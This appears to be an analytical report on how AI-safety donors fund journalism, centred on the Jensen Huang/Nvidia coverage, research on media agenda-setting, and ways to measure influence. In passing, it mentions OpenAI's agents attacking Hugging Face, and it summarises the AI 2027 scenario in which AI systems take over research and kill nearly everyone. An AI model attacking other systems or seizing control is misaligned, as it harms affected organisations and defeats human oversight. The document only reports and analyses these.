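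The next day, *Transformer* published Tarbell's most direct intervention, *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim, 2026). Hashim argued that Huang had misled employees, investors and the public, and that an undisclosed relationship with a large customer was a conflict of interest under Nvidia's own code of conduct. Hashim wrote that these grounds would hold even if the executive were "an ordinary civilian." Nearly all his evidence came from the *Times*, the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and Nvidia's own documents.

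According to Amuse on X, four Tarbell fellows published stories about the affair on November 10. Silberling (2026), in *The unfolding Jensen Huang scandal*, recounts that on November 11 the *Times* published a further report about Huang's conduct at Nvidia, and that by early the next morning he was no longer chief executive. Nvidia announced his resignation that day, November 12. In *Jensen Huang Resigns After Having Another Affair*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that the board had been preparing to remove him. Huang's departure three days after *Transformer* called for it is poor evidence that the newsletter had any part in it, because the board had a new *Times* report and its own inquiry to consider.

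Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that President Trump told CNBC his own intervention had been "very important". It also reported that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether the executive was a spy. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the board had relied on advice from senior officials that Huang posed no national security risk, and that the board's internal investigation would continue. The reinstatement does not prove the coverage wrong, since much of the coverage concerned misleading statements and a conflict of interest. The spying allegation was still unproven when *The Biggest Questions Jensen Huang Will Face in Congress This Week* (Wright, 2026) previewed Huang's appearances before lawmakers on December 1 and 3.

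### The critics' list

Amuse on X's own summaries of the four November 10 stories do not support its claim that they carried "one message". According to those summaries, *The Verge* said Huang's conduct endangered America's position in the AI race, *USA Today* covered risks to national security, *The Dispatch* said the affair could reshape the contest over chips, and the *South China Morning Post* explained who the Megaspeed executive was. The first three stories are similar, and two of them quoted the same analyst, whose institute shares donors with Tarbell. None of the four fellows calls for Huang to go in these summaries.

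The newsletter also lists fellows at the *Los Angeles Times*, CNBC and NPR, for a total of seven with bylines or credits in four days. Bass's count appears in an article from the financial blog ZeroHedge that Freedom Bunker reposted. He found 16 pieces from fellows at seven newsrooms, plus four by a former fellow at NBC News, but the article does not give the period he covered. His list includes *Newcomer* and *Scientific American*, which Amuse on X does not mention, but not The Verge or *USA Today*. Five newsrooms appear on both lists.

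The two lists could differ because they cover different dates or use different definitions of a Huang story. But both come from opponents of Tarbell, so anyone relying on the bylines should first check them in the outlets' archives.

Most of the cases the critics describe included some disclosure. *The Verge* identified its writer as a senior Tarbell fellow, and *USA Today*'s reporter mentioned her fellowship in the article, according to Amuse on X. Freedom Bunker notes that *The Dispatch*'s reporter mentions Tarbell in his biography. *Transformer*'s call for Huang to resign had no funding note, although the newsletter's ethics page names its main funder.

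Freedom Bunker quotes Tarbell's general claim that its donors "have no editorial control", but includes no reply from Tarbell or the newsrooms to the charge of a campaign. The article also concedes that no grant record ties money to a particular story, that the *Times* broke the news, and that the analyst whom Bass found most often in the coverage works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a long-established foreign policy institute.

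### What other outlets wrote

Outlets on neither critic's list covered the affair from much the same angle. Cheng (2026), in *Nvidia’s CEO and the Chinese Spy Honeytrap*, discussed the affair's geopolitical implications and its impact on the AI industry for the entertainment news site TheWrap on November 9, the day before the fellows' stories. Watching America's *The Spying Affair Scandal Surrounding Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), dated November 10, suggests in the rest of its headline that the affair could shape "the US-China AI Race." *How Powerful Is Nvidia*, an explainer from the Indian outlet The Quint, covered chips, sanctions and regulation.

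Politico also reported that American officials feared China could gain an advantage in AI, according to NV's Russian-language summary, *У Китая повсюду свои щупальца*. Politico's report added that restricting Nvidia could do the United States more harm than good, a warning that supporters of export controls would not welcome. Politico is an imperfect comparison because it once carried an investigation that Tarbell had helped to fund.

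The outlets differed more in the conclusions they drew. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argued that the scandal was a reason to speed up AI development "even as the doomers cry catastrophe." *Nvidia runs the AI world* (2026), dated November 10, focused on the risk to investors and quoted a venture capitalist who called Huang "irreplaceable". After Huang resigned, Business Today's *Jensen Huang resignation sparks backlash* collected protests from Elon Musk and other technology leaders. If the summaries are right, the fellows published nothing comparable in his defence. But news stories do not normally take sides on whether an executive should stay, and seven reporters are too few to tell a shared slant from ordinary practice.

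The framing of the fellows' stories also doesn't fit the AI safety movement's main concerns well. The worry in The Verge's story was that America might lose its lead in AI, which is also Croucher's worry and a common accelerationist argument for moving faster. *Transformer* had itself published a critical article in May headlined "How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race". A story about falling behind China would do little for a donor who wanted to spread fear of runaway AI. It would be more useful to one who wanted tighter export controls, because it gives readers a reason to distrust Nvidia's lobbying against them. That is the more serious version of the critics' charge, but unfunded outlets used the same framing, so it is hard to attribute the framing to Tarbell's money.

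The spying claim, the weakest part of the coverage, did not originate with the fellows. The *Times* report of November 11, as quoted by Mowshowitz, described the executive as someone "who U.S. intelligence determined is a Chinese spy." Two days earlier, Hashim had written, a little more cautiously, that the government believed she was one. In late November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials lacked conclusive intelligence that Beijing had given her a mission, and that some considered her links to Chinese intelligence circumstantial. Any reporter who relied on the earlier stories would have repeated the overstatement, regardless of who funded their work.

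A fairer test would be how quickly each outlet corrected itself. In a later post, thezvi changed his description of the executive to "suspected of" spying after officials expressed doubts, and put the probability that she was a spy between 50 and 95 percent. He criticized Huang as harshly as before, because his main complaint was about chips reaching China. A researcher could record when each outlet began to write "suspected" and compare funded reporters with others.

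Other critics of the coverage blamed the press in general. In *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*, a post on a software developer's blog, Tsai (2026) called the reporting "high on innuendo and poor sourcing" and thought its timing suspicious, but did not mention Tarbell. The Asian American Journalists Association said reporting on espionage allegations was legitimate but objected to headlines that made a joke of Huang's name, according to Owen (2026), in *News outlets’ use of Jensen Huang’s name as a punch line*.

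The critics have a better case against *Machine Gods*, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton's Tarbell-funded show. Freedom Bunker reports that five of its first 11 episodes covered the story. On November 11 Roose said it "might be the most significant intelligence operation since the Cold War." That was a large claim to make on unproven evidence. He also noted, however, that Huang had opposed strict export controls long before the relationship began. According to Amuse on X, Roose wrote after the resignation that Huang "had to go."

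Commentators elsewhere were nearly as excited. The forecaster Nate Silver wrote that people were underestimating "how seismic" the story was. Roose and Newton had also made *Hard Fork* for years before Tarbell's grant, so a researcher could check whether earlier episodes were gentler on Nvidia or on technology executives. They changed employers at about the time of the grant, which would complicate the comparison. Without that comparison, no one can rule out that the grant paid for opinions they already held.

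### Whether four stories in a day is suspicious

Amuse on X presents the four stories of November 10 as evidence of coordination. They are weak evidence without an estimate of how many stories about Huang the fellows would have published anyway. Suppose each of the 24 fellows publishes 0.4 stories per working day, or two a week, all of them about AI, and that 40 percent of AI stories that day concerned Huang. The fellows would then be expected to publish 24 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 3.84, stories about him that day without coordinating, so four would not be unusual.

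Both rates are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them. The last column of the table also assumes that the fellows work independently and that each publishes at most one Huang story that day.

| Stories per fellow per working day | Share of AI stories about Huang | Expected Huang stories | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 5.8 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 3.8 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 1.9 | 12% |
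| 0.2 | 40% | 1.9 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1% |

A fellow at a daily news site might well publish two stories a week, but one working on investigations might publish one a month. The 40 percent is even less certain. The story was enormous, and Fortune's *Jensen Huang* page lists at least three pieces on it from as late as November 18. But Anthropic was about to go public that month, so AI reporters had other work. The five *Machine Gods* episodes out of 11 come to 45 percent, but using a Tarbell-funded show to decide what is normal would be circular.

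The rates in the first set of assumptions seem too high, judging by the critics' own figures. At those rates, about 12 different fellows would have published a Huang story over four working days, but Amuse on X found seven. Either its list is incomplete or the true rate was about half the assumed one. At half the rate, fellows would publish about two stories a day on average, and four or more on roughly one day in eight.

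However, Amuse on X drew attention to November 10, the busiest day, rather than a day picked at random. If seven fellows each published one story on a randomly chosen day out of four, the chance that at least one day had four or more stories would be 28 percent. This calculation does not depend on estimates of how much fellows write or how large the scandal was. It understates how likely a cluster was, because the days were not alike. Huang made his admission on a Sunday, and a reporter who began an explainer on Monday would often publish it on Tuesday, November 10.

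Reporters who follow the same news will publish on the same days without speaking to each other, so even a very low figure in the table would not by itself suggest coordination. A better check would be to count the Huang stories published on November 10 by 24 AI reporters at similar outlets who have no tie to Tarbell. If they also published about four, the date would need no special explanation, but if they published none, critics would have reason to ask for the fellows' messages to each other and to Tarbell.

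The calculation also leaves out whether the fellows would have had their jobs without Tarbell's money. Without it, some of those newsrooms might have had nobody free to write about Huang that Tuesday, or might have run a wire story instead. Even if 24 independent AI reporters would also have produced four stories, Tarbell's money could still be the reason some of these stories existed.

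## Do policymakers read this coverage, and does it move them?

Extra stories about AI can affect policy only if four things happen. A policymaker comes across the coverage, or hears about it from someone who has (exposure). She decides that AI deserves some of her time (attention). She comes to think something new about it (belief). And she does something she would not otherwise have done, such as calling a hearing or changing a bill (action). Exposure may not lead to action, since a senator could read every issue of *Transformer* and still vote as her party's leaders asked.

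Researchers have studied all four links, but mostly on topics other than AI and often with readers who don't hold office, so applying their results to outlets funded by AI safety donors takes some guesswork.

### Exposure

The communications firm Avoq surveyed Washington policy insiders for its *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026). It found that Democrats read a lot of news sites, while Republicans read newsletters much more than other news sources. MAGA insiders, whom Avoq treats as a separate group, favour X and search engines.

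A fellow's story on a news site is thus more likely to reach Democrats, while *Transformer* comes in the format Republicans prefer. Neither is a promising way to reach MAGA insiders, whose most followed opinion leader is Elon Musk. The most followed opinion leader among Democrats is Ezra Klein, who warns about AI and is paid by the *New York Times*. A Democratic aide who worries about AI may well have been influenced by him without reading any donor-funded coverage.

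The survey is a rough guide at best. Its "insiders" include advocates and other political professionals as well as policymakers, Avoq's announcement gives no sample size, and the firm's business is helping clients reach these people.

It is also hard to tell from subscriber numbers how many policymakers read this coverage. Congress has about 12,000 aides, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). If one in ten of *Transformer*'s 6,000 or so subscribers in 2025 worked for Congress, the newsletter would have reached about 600 aides, or 5 percent, and some of them will not have read it. But most aides never work on AI legislation, so that 5 percent could include many of those who do.

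Policymakers can also learn about a story without seeing the original. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) describes earlier research by the political scientist Larry Bartels, who found that the *New York Times* influenced Congress only indirectly, through ABC's television news. Journalists follow each other closely, so a Tarbell fellow's scoop in a trade publication could reach a senator through a broadcaster with no connection to Tarbell. Counting only the fellow's own readers would leave out policymakers reached this way.

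Policymakers may now also get this coverage through chatbots. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. About 27 percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent a year earlier and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least daily. An aide who asks a chatbot about the risks of AI agents could get an answer that draws on a Tarbell fellow's article, without learning which outlet published it or who paid the reporter. But the survey asked about policy topics in general, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

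All of these figures are for the United States. Tarbell also wants stories about policy in Britain and the European Union, but comparable surveys of where MPs and EU officials learn about AI are hard to find. No one seems to have published a list of the hearings, bills and official reports that cite safety-funded outlets, which would at least show that policymakers or their staff had seen the stories.

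### Attention

News coverage can make people think an issue is important without changing their opinion of it. This effect, called agenda-setting, is the best-studied way that news might affect policymakers.

In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) tested how news coverage affects public discussion by persuading newsrooms to publish stories in randomly chosen weeks. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. Each time, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly picked one for the stories to run. They repeated this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

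The stories prompted Americans to post about 13,000 extra messages on Twitter in the policy area over the following week, equal to 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume. Measured against the whole week, the increase was 10.4 percent. Opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points in the articles' ideological direction. Some people may have changed their minds, or people who already agreed with the articles may have become more willing to speak up.

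An average of about three small outlets produced this effect, and Tarbell has about two dozen fellows, many of them in much larger newsrooms. King and colleagues also looked informally at a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water. Discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 percent the day it ran, compared with 19 percent on the first day in the experiment. But they had deliberately chosen quiet weeks for the experiment and excluded breaking news, so a fellow's explainer would probably have added much less to the conversation in September 2026, when every outlet was already covering AI.

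The experiment measured what the public said, which officials may not have noticed. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* provides some evidence that they do notice. Schiff used statistical models of how public discussion and federal policymakers' messages about AI changed over time, and found that public discussion tended to come first. Together, the two studies suggest an indirect route, in which news prompts public discussion and that discussion gets policymakers' attention. But public discussion could come first without causing policymakers to respond. For example, a new AI model could prompt the public to comment within hours and a senator's office a week later.

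Schiff found that policymakers followed the public in paying attention to AI's effects on the economy, but that the public had no special influence on how much attention they paid to AI's ethical implications. If the public has no special influence on their attention to other AI risks either, Tarbell's grants for stories about jobs might do more to get officials' attention than its grants for stories about safety.

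Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested legislators more directly. Together with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, others expert information, and a control group only background on the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

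Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. These increases are relative. If 5 percent of the control offices had engaged, a 34 percent increase would bring the figure to 6.7 percent, or about one extra office in every 59. Clicking on a link is also a very small commitment. Still, the experiment suggests that a well-told story can interest legislators in a technical subject about as well as expert information can, which is encouraging for funders of journalism. Ethical and economic framings worked equally well here, unlike in the study of public discussion, perhaps because an office that opens an email about AI is already curious.

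The political scientists Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 studies of whether the media influence politicians' priorities. Almost half found a strong effect, four found a considerable one, and the rest found a weak effect or hardly any. They noticed that all the studies with strong effects had measured symbolic politics, such as presidential speeches. Studies of legislation and spending usually found much weaker effects. More than thirty further studies appeared between 2005 and 2015, according to *Introduction. Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*, so the count of 19 is out of date, but it is still useful to distinguish symbolic politics from legislation and spending.

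AI has several of the features that Walgrave and Van Aelst associate with more media influence. It is a new issue on which many politicians have no fixed position. Most cannot observe a frontier laboratory's safety practices themselves, so they depend on others for information. Much of the coverage is also negative, which encourages people to look to government for a solution. Other features make media influence less likely. Responsibility for AI is spread across many committees, agencies and states, which makes it easier for each to wait for the others. Experts also disagree about the danger and the remedy, and stories full of caveats tend to prompt less action than stories with an obvious villain and fix.

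AI is also becoming a more familiar issue to legislators. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support for regulation in both parties, and legislators willing to defer to academics and other non-partisan experts. Only 129 of 7,355 legislators responded, so those with an interest in AI were probably overrepresented. Since then, lobbying has become better organised and the parties have begun to divide. In 2022, a Tarbell reporter could have been the first person to explain AI risk to a legislator, who by now has probably already heard her party's view.

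### Belief

In *Media and agenda setting*, Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) used an experiment to test how a single television investigation into home health care fraud affected the views of the public, interest group leaders and policymakers. The programme changed how important the public and policymakers thought the issue was. According to Walgrave and Van Aelst's summary of the results, policymakers also thought government action was more urgent after watching.

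This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers questioned people in government instead of inferring their views from speeches. But it concerns one programme from more than forty years ago, when Americans had far fewer channels. It is also easier to agree that fraud against patients is urgent than to agree on how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

A much larger recent study, *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025), gives less reason to expect news coverage to change minds. It reports four experiments, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, run with Focus Online, a German news portal with a very large readership. About 15,200 participants in all saw either a true or a false version of the news, presented either as the portal's own reporting or as sponsored content, which advertisers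 pay to place.

Whether news was true or false had a large effect on what readers knew, but almost no effect on their political attitudes or the policies they wanted, at least in the short term. The portal's own reporting had only a modestly larger effect on knowledge than the sponsored content did.

If policymakers respond the same way, an aide could learn from a Tarbell fellow what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and still hold the same view of regulation. But the German readers probably had long-held opinions about crime and the economy. A 27-year-old aide who has just taken over a senator's technology work may have no view on whether AI labs should let outsiders test their models, and could be easier to influence. The experiment also compared true stories with false ones, while Tarbell's critics worry more about accurate stories that stress danger over benefits.

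Agenda-setting research tracks how prominent an issue is but reveals little about how people define it, as Van Aelst (2014) points out in *Media, Political Agendas and Public Policy*. It is therefore of little help in studying the effects of framing, meaning which aspects of an issue a story stresses. A senator who starts to treat AI as urgent after reading a fellow's story might want stricter safety rules, or might equally want to remove every obstacle to beating China.

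Opinion polls of officials cannot show whether this coverage influences them unless pollsters ask where the opinions came from. The Institute for Family Studies reported a survey in which 57 percent of congressional aides preferred a combination of federal and state AI rules to a single federal standard. Many AI safety groups would welcome that result, because they have supported state laws. But an aide could hold the same view out of respect for states' rights, or because her senator used to be a governor.

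### Action

The programme made the public more concerned about home health care, but Cook and colleagues concluded that this concern did not produce the policy changes that followed. Those changes came out of collaboration between journalists and government staff.

In the 1983 study, the reporters' contacts in government mattered more than the size or mood of the audience. Arguments about Tarbell usually assume instead that a story has to alarm readers, who then put pressure on politicians. For AI, the equivalent might be a fellow who brings a committee aide documents about a broken safety promise, and an aide who schedules a hearing to follow publication. Investigative reporters routinely have this kind of contact when they ask officials to respond to their findings. Readership figures would not show it, and it could happen whether or not a donor paid the reporter.

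Other research gives reasons to expect little action from coverage alone. Walgrave and Van Aelst cite the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed Washington insiders and concluded that the media mostly reported what government was already doing. Another study in their review found that *New York Times* coverage of three safety laws followed the Senate's progress instead of leading it. Coverage of AI bills probably often follows legislation too. If reporters cover a bill because a legislator has introduced it, a researcher may find that coverage and legislative activity rose together even though the coverage didn't prompt the bill.

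Politicians may also act on coverage without changing their own minds. Walgrave and Van Aelst argue that politicians respond to coverage mainly because they take it as a sign of what voters think, or will soon think. A senator who privately considers the fear of AI overblown might still call a hearing after a week of alarming headlines. But the easiest way to reassure voters is to give a speech or write to a chief executive, and such gestures are much more common than laws because they do not require votes or money.

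Election campaigns weaken the effect further. In most of the campaign studies that Walgrave and Van Aelst reviewed, parties and candidates set the media's priorities, and the media had little influence on theirs. AI coverage surged in September and October 2026, during the campaign for the American midterm elections, so a candidate who talked about AI may have been responding more to her campaign's polling than to the news.

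### Four cases from AI policy

On a few well-known occasions, a text or film about AI has reached people at the top of government. These cases are useful mainly for showing how much the link between a work and policymakers can vary.

In March 2023 *Time* published an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. He wrote that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die." The next day a Fox News reporter, Peter Doocy, asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the claim at the daily briefing. People in the room laughed, and she replied that the government was already working on its approach to AI's risks.

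No safety donor is known to have paid for the article, which *Time* ran as opinion. But Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn had both helped to support Yudkowsky, its author, by giving money to his institute. That tie is indirect, and it would have existed even if *Time* had never taken a Tarbell fellow. The case shows that the article was noticed and got a few seconds of attention. No government adopted the halt Yudkowsky wanted. The Future of Life Institute had published its open letter calling for a six-month pause a week earlier, so the White House would have faced questions about AI that week even without the article.

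Ian Hogarth's case is a better candidate for real influence. Hogarth, a British technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that urged governments to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI". In June the British government appointed him to chair its new £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Safety Institute. There is no sign that a safety donor paid for the essay. Hogarth had his own stake in the subject as an investor in AI companies, including Anthropic. When he took the post, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build advanced AI models.

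The government had announced the taskforce in March, before the essay appeared, so the essay can't be credited with creating the institute. It may have helped Hogarth get the job, but he was already well known in technology circles as co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, and ministers might have chosen him anyway. If the essay did tip the decision, a newspaper article without money from safety donors had more effect on British AI policy than any story they funded is known to have had.

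Donors had a larger part in AI 2027, a scenario published online in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced it, runs on donations, and Tallinn has been one of its donors. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper but had not listened to Douthat's podcast interview with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

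Vance brought up AI 2027 himself, which is about as good as evidence of exposure gets. There is less evidence that it persuaded him. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He sounded more open than in his Paris speech of February 2025, when he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", but a long interview leaves more room for reflection than a speech does. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 was still mainly about winning a race. AI 2027 is also a think tank's forecast, so the fact that it reached Vance is weak evidence that he would read a Tarbell fellow in *USA Today*.

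The last case involves no donor. At Camp David in 2023, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the villain is a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October.

Reed's account is evidence of exposure, attention and belief, which is more than there is for either article, but it does not show that the film changed the order. Biden's staff were already working on AI, and Reed said the president had also seen fake images of himself and heard how convincingly software could copy a voice. Reed was promoting a new policy, which gave him a reason to tell a good anecdote. If this evidence is too weak to credit the order to a film with a large marketing budget, critics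 need strong evidence to credit a law to a newsletter.

### Fellows, witnesses and lobbyists

Donors can inform or influence policymakers without going through journalists. In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and the first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million.

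The offices belonged to both parties, though Tani later recalled the story as one about Senate Democrats. They included the offices of the three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was drafting a plan to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

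A fellow in a Senate office can influence a decision much more directly than a reporter can, because she sees the senator's staff every day and her job is to advise them on technology. Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Two fellows attended Schumer's closed meeting with technology executives and researchers in September 2023.

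A fellow's presence in a congressional office does not prove influence. Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides and that Heinrich made the decisions. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, while the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow mostly worked on a law about semiconductors and research. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows' offices for them or screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Yet Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but added that it valued ideological diversity. Tarbell's early recruitment notices had a similar tension.

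Open Philanthropy also funded many of the experts whom Congress consults. Politico counted $97 million in grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019 and 2021, and $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, in spring 2023. These grants total nearly five times what the foundation has given Tarbell, although some of the money paid for work on biosecurity and other subjects.

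RAND researcher Jeff Alstott wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed AI licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September 2023 he testified to a Senate panel about catastrophic risk. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." The word "underscored" suggests that Romney was already afraid, but few newspaper articles can be shown to have had even that much effect on a senator. RAND said its donors had no influence on its recommendations.

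Congress has not adopted the AI licensing system that Alstott wanted, even though the proposal had fellows in the right offices, witnesses before the right committee, and a sympathetic senator. This is a reason for caution about claims that news coverage changes policy.

Horizon has access partly because Congress has few technical experts of its own. *Transformer*'s *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues for more in-house expertise, and notes that the technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, has grown from 49 staff in 2019 to more than 100. *Transformer* has an interest in the subject because it offers to inform the same people, but legislators with trusted in-house experts would have less need of either a newsletter or a fellow.

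Policymakers also learn about AI from other outsiders. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has long placed scientists in government. One of them, Kiri Wagstaff, worked on machine learning at NASA before advising Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 (Wagstaff, 2026). Universities hold private briefings. A travel file from the House Committee on Ethics (2026) includes an invitation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to an AI seminar for senior congressional staff. An aide probably learns more from a day with a professor than from a month of headlines, and the professor could hold any view on AI.

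Policymakers also hear from lobbyists. The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety group that ran out of money in 2025, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Its staff said that offices had accepted their edits to three draft bills. These are the group's own claims, but someone could check the edits against earlier drafts. Tarbell's supporters and critics have produced no comparable evidence of a news story's influence. AI companies can afford far more lobbyists than the Center could.

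These routes overlap. A Senate aide might hear about AI licensing from a Horizon fellow in her office, a RAND witness, a lobbyist and an article in *Time*, and some of the same donors could have funded all four. If her senator then supported a licensing bill, the article would be the easiest influence to find because it is public, but it would quite possibly be the least important.

### How strong each link is

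At least some policymakers have almost certainly read or watched the work of Tarbell fellows, since the fellows' host newsrooms include some of the largest in the United States. The number who do so regularly is unknown, and for Britain and the EU even a rough estimate would be a guess.

Safety-funded outlets plausibly draw policymakers' attention to AI. Small outlets can get people talking about a subject when there is little other news, and officials seem to notice what the public is discussing. This effect was probably strongest before the summer of 2026, because fewer reporters covered AI then and many policymakers had given it little thought.

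Good reporting can teach policymakers facts and persuade them that a problem is more urgent than they had assumed. There is much less reason to think it changes which policies they want, except perhaps among aides and legislators who are new to AI.

The evidence is weakest on whether this coverage changes what policymakers do. None of the cases above shows safety-funded journalism changing a decision, although private contact between reporters and officials could have changed one without leaving a public record. If a clear example emerges, it will more likely involve an investigation that gave a committee new facts than a general increase in alarming coverage.

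## How the combined influence could be measured

Adding up the readers of all the outlets funded by AI safety donors would not measure their combined influence on policymakers, because the same person may read several of them. Suppose three outlets each reach 20 percent of congressional aides. Their combined reach is 20 percent if the same aides read all three, and 60 percent if no aide reads more than one. The outlets' subscriber counts would be the same in both cases.

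Reach also doesn't measure how much a reader depends on an outlet. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where Do People Get Their News?*, imagine a country with six news sources, each of which reaches a third of the population. One third of the people follow a single source, another third follow two, and the rest follow three. The first group's only source gets a third of the country's attention, while each of the last group's three sources gets a ninth. An aide who learned about AI only from *Transformer* would be like someone in the first group, but an aide who works on AI probably reads half a dozen other sources.

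Outlets also copy each other. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2019) traced stories through French online news in 2013. Other sites reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes, and only 33 percent of the content was original. Safety-funded reporting can spread in the same way. According to Tarbell's appeal on Manifund, the *New York Times*, Politico and the *Financial Times* have all cited *Transformer*. But Tarbell fellows also repeat other outlets' scoops, as they did with the *Times* reporting on Jensen Huang, and Tarbell should get little credit or blame for those stories.

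Sources that look separate can share a donor, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Each writer may still have reached the same conclusion independently.

### The share of AI coverage that reaches policymakers

The most direct measure is the share of policymakers' AI news that comes from safety-funded reporting. Researchers would calculate this share for each policymaker and then average the results. Suppose 10 percent of the average aide's AI reading comes from a news site where a fellow writes a fifth of the AI stories, and 2 percent comes from *Transformer*. The safety-funded share is then 10 × 0.2 + 2, or 4 percent.

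Measuring the combined influence requires a survey of which news sources policymakers and their staff read. Kennedy and Prat built a table of this kind of data for 36 countries, with a row for each person and a column for each news source, and a survey of legislative staff could use the same layout. It also requires a list of the funded stories within each outlet. Otherwise, an aide who reads Bloomberg would count as a reader of Tarbell-funded work even if she had never opened an article by a Tarbell fellow.

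Counting newsrooms is a poor measure of influence because their audiences differ in size. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, proposed a Diversity Index that gave every outlet of the same type in a city the same weight, so in New York the *Times* counted for no more than the *Staten Island Advance*. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, a federal appeals court threw the index out for its "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies." Amuse on X makes a similar mistake when it complains that Tarbell has a reporter in two dozen newsrooms, without accounting for the difference in audience between a national broadcaster and a small newsletter.

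Even an accurate share would measure exposure rather than persuasion. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) uses a related index as an upper bound on how far an outlet could change an election. According to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*, an outlet with the whole electorate's attention would have a power of 100 percent if voters believed everything they heard, and zero if nothing could change their minds. The upper bound does not apply to policymakers, because voters have one vote each, while one aide to a committee chair may have more influence than a hundred other aides.

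### Concentration of funding

A common way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share of the income and add up the results. The total is 1 if there is a single funder and approaches zero as the money spreads out. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's 88.9 percent of Tarbell's income contributes 0.790, Jaan Tallinn's 8.1 percent contributes 0.007, and the other nine funders together add less than 0.001. The total is about 0.80, compared with 0.09 if all 11 funders had given the same amount. Dividing 1 by Tarbell's total shows that its income is as concentrated as if it came from about 1.25 equal funders.

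Errors in the list of donors make little difference to the index. Leaving out the six donors whose gifts Tarbell returned still gives an index of 0.80. If Longview Philanthropy gave $1 million that Manifund missed, the index falls to 0.74, or 1.35 equal funders. The date of the calculation matters more, since the index was about 0.60, or 1.7 equal funders, before Coefficient Giving's $16.81 million grant in February 2026. Tarbell has therefore become more dependent on one donor as it has grown.

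The index does not measure editorial control. Tarbell would lose most of its income if Coefficient Giving left, and its director must know that. But the score would be 0.80 whether the foundation approved every headline or never read a story. Ten equal donors who all wanted the same coverage would score only 0.1. The index also covers only Tarbell's income, not that of Bloomberg or NPR. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told the Washington Examiner that host newsrooms have "complete autonomy from Tarbell", but the index can't show whether he is right.

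For some kinds of influence, the number of independent outlets matters more than the number of donors. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes a politician who, to suppress a damaging story, has to compensate every outlet that could publish it for the lost scoop, so suppression costs more when there are more outlets. A donor who wanted to bury a story about itself would have the same problem, since most of the newsrooms that could run it take no money from Tarbell.

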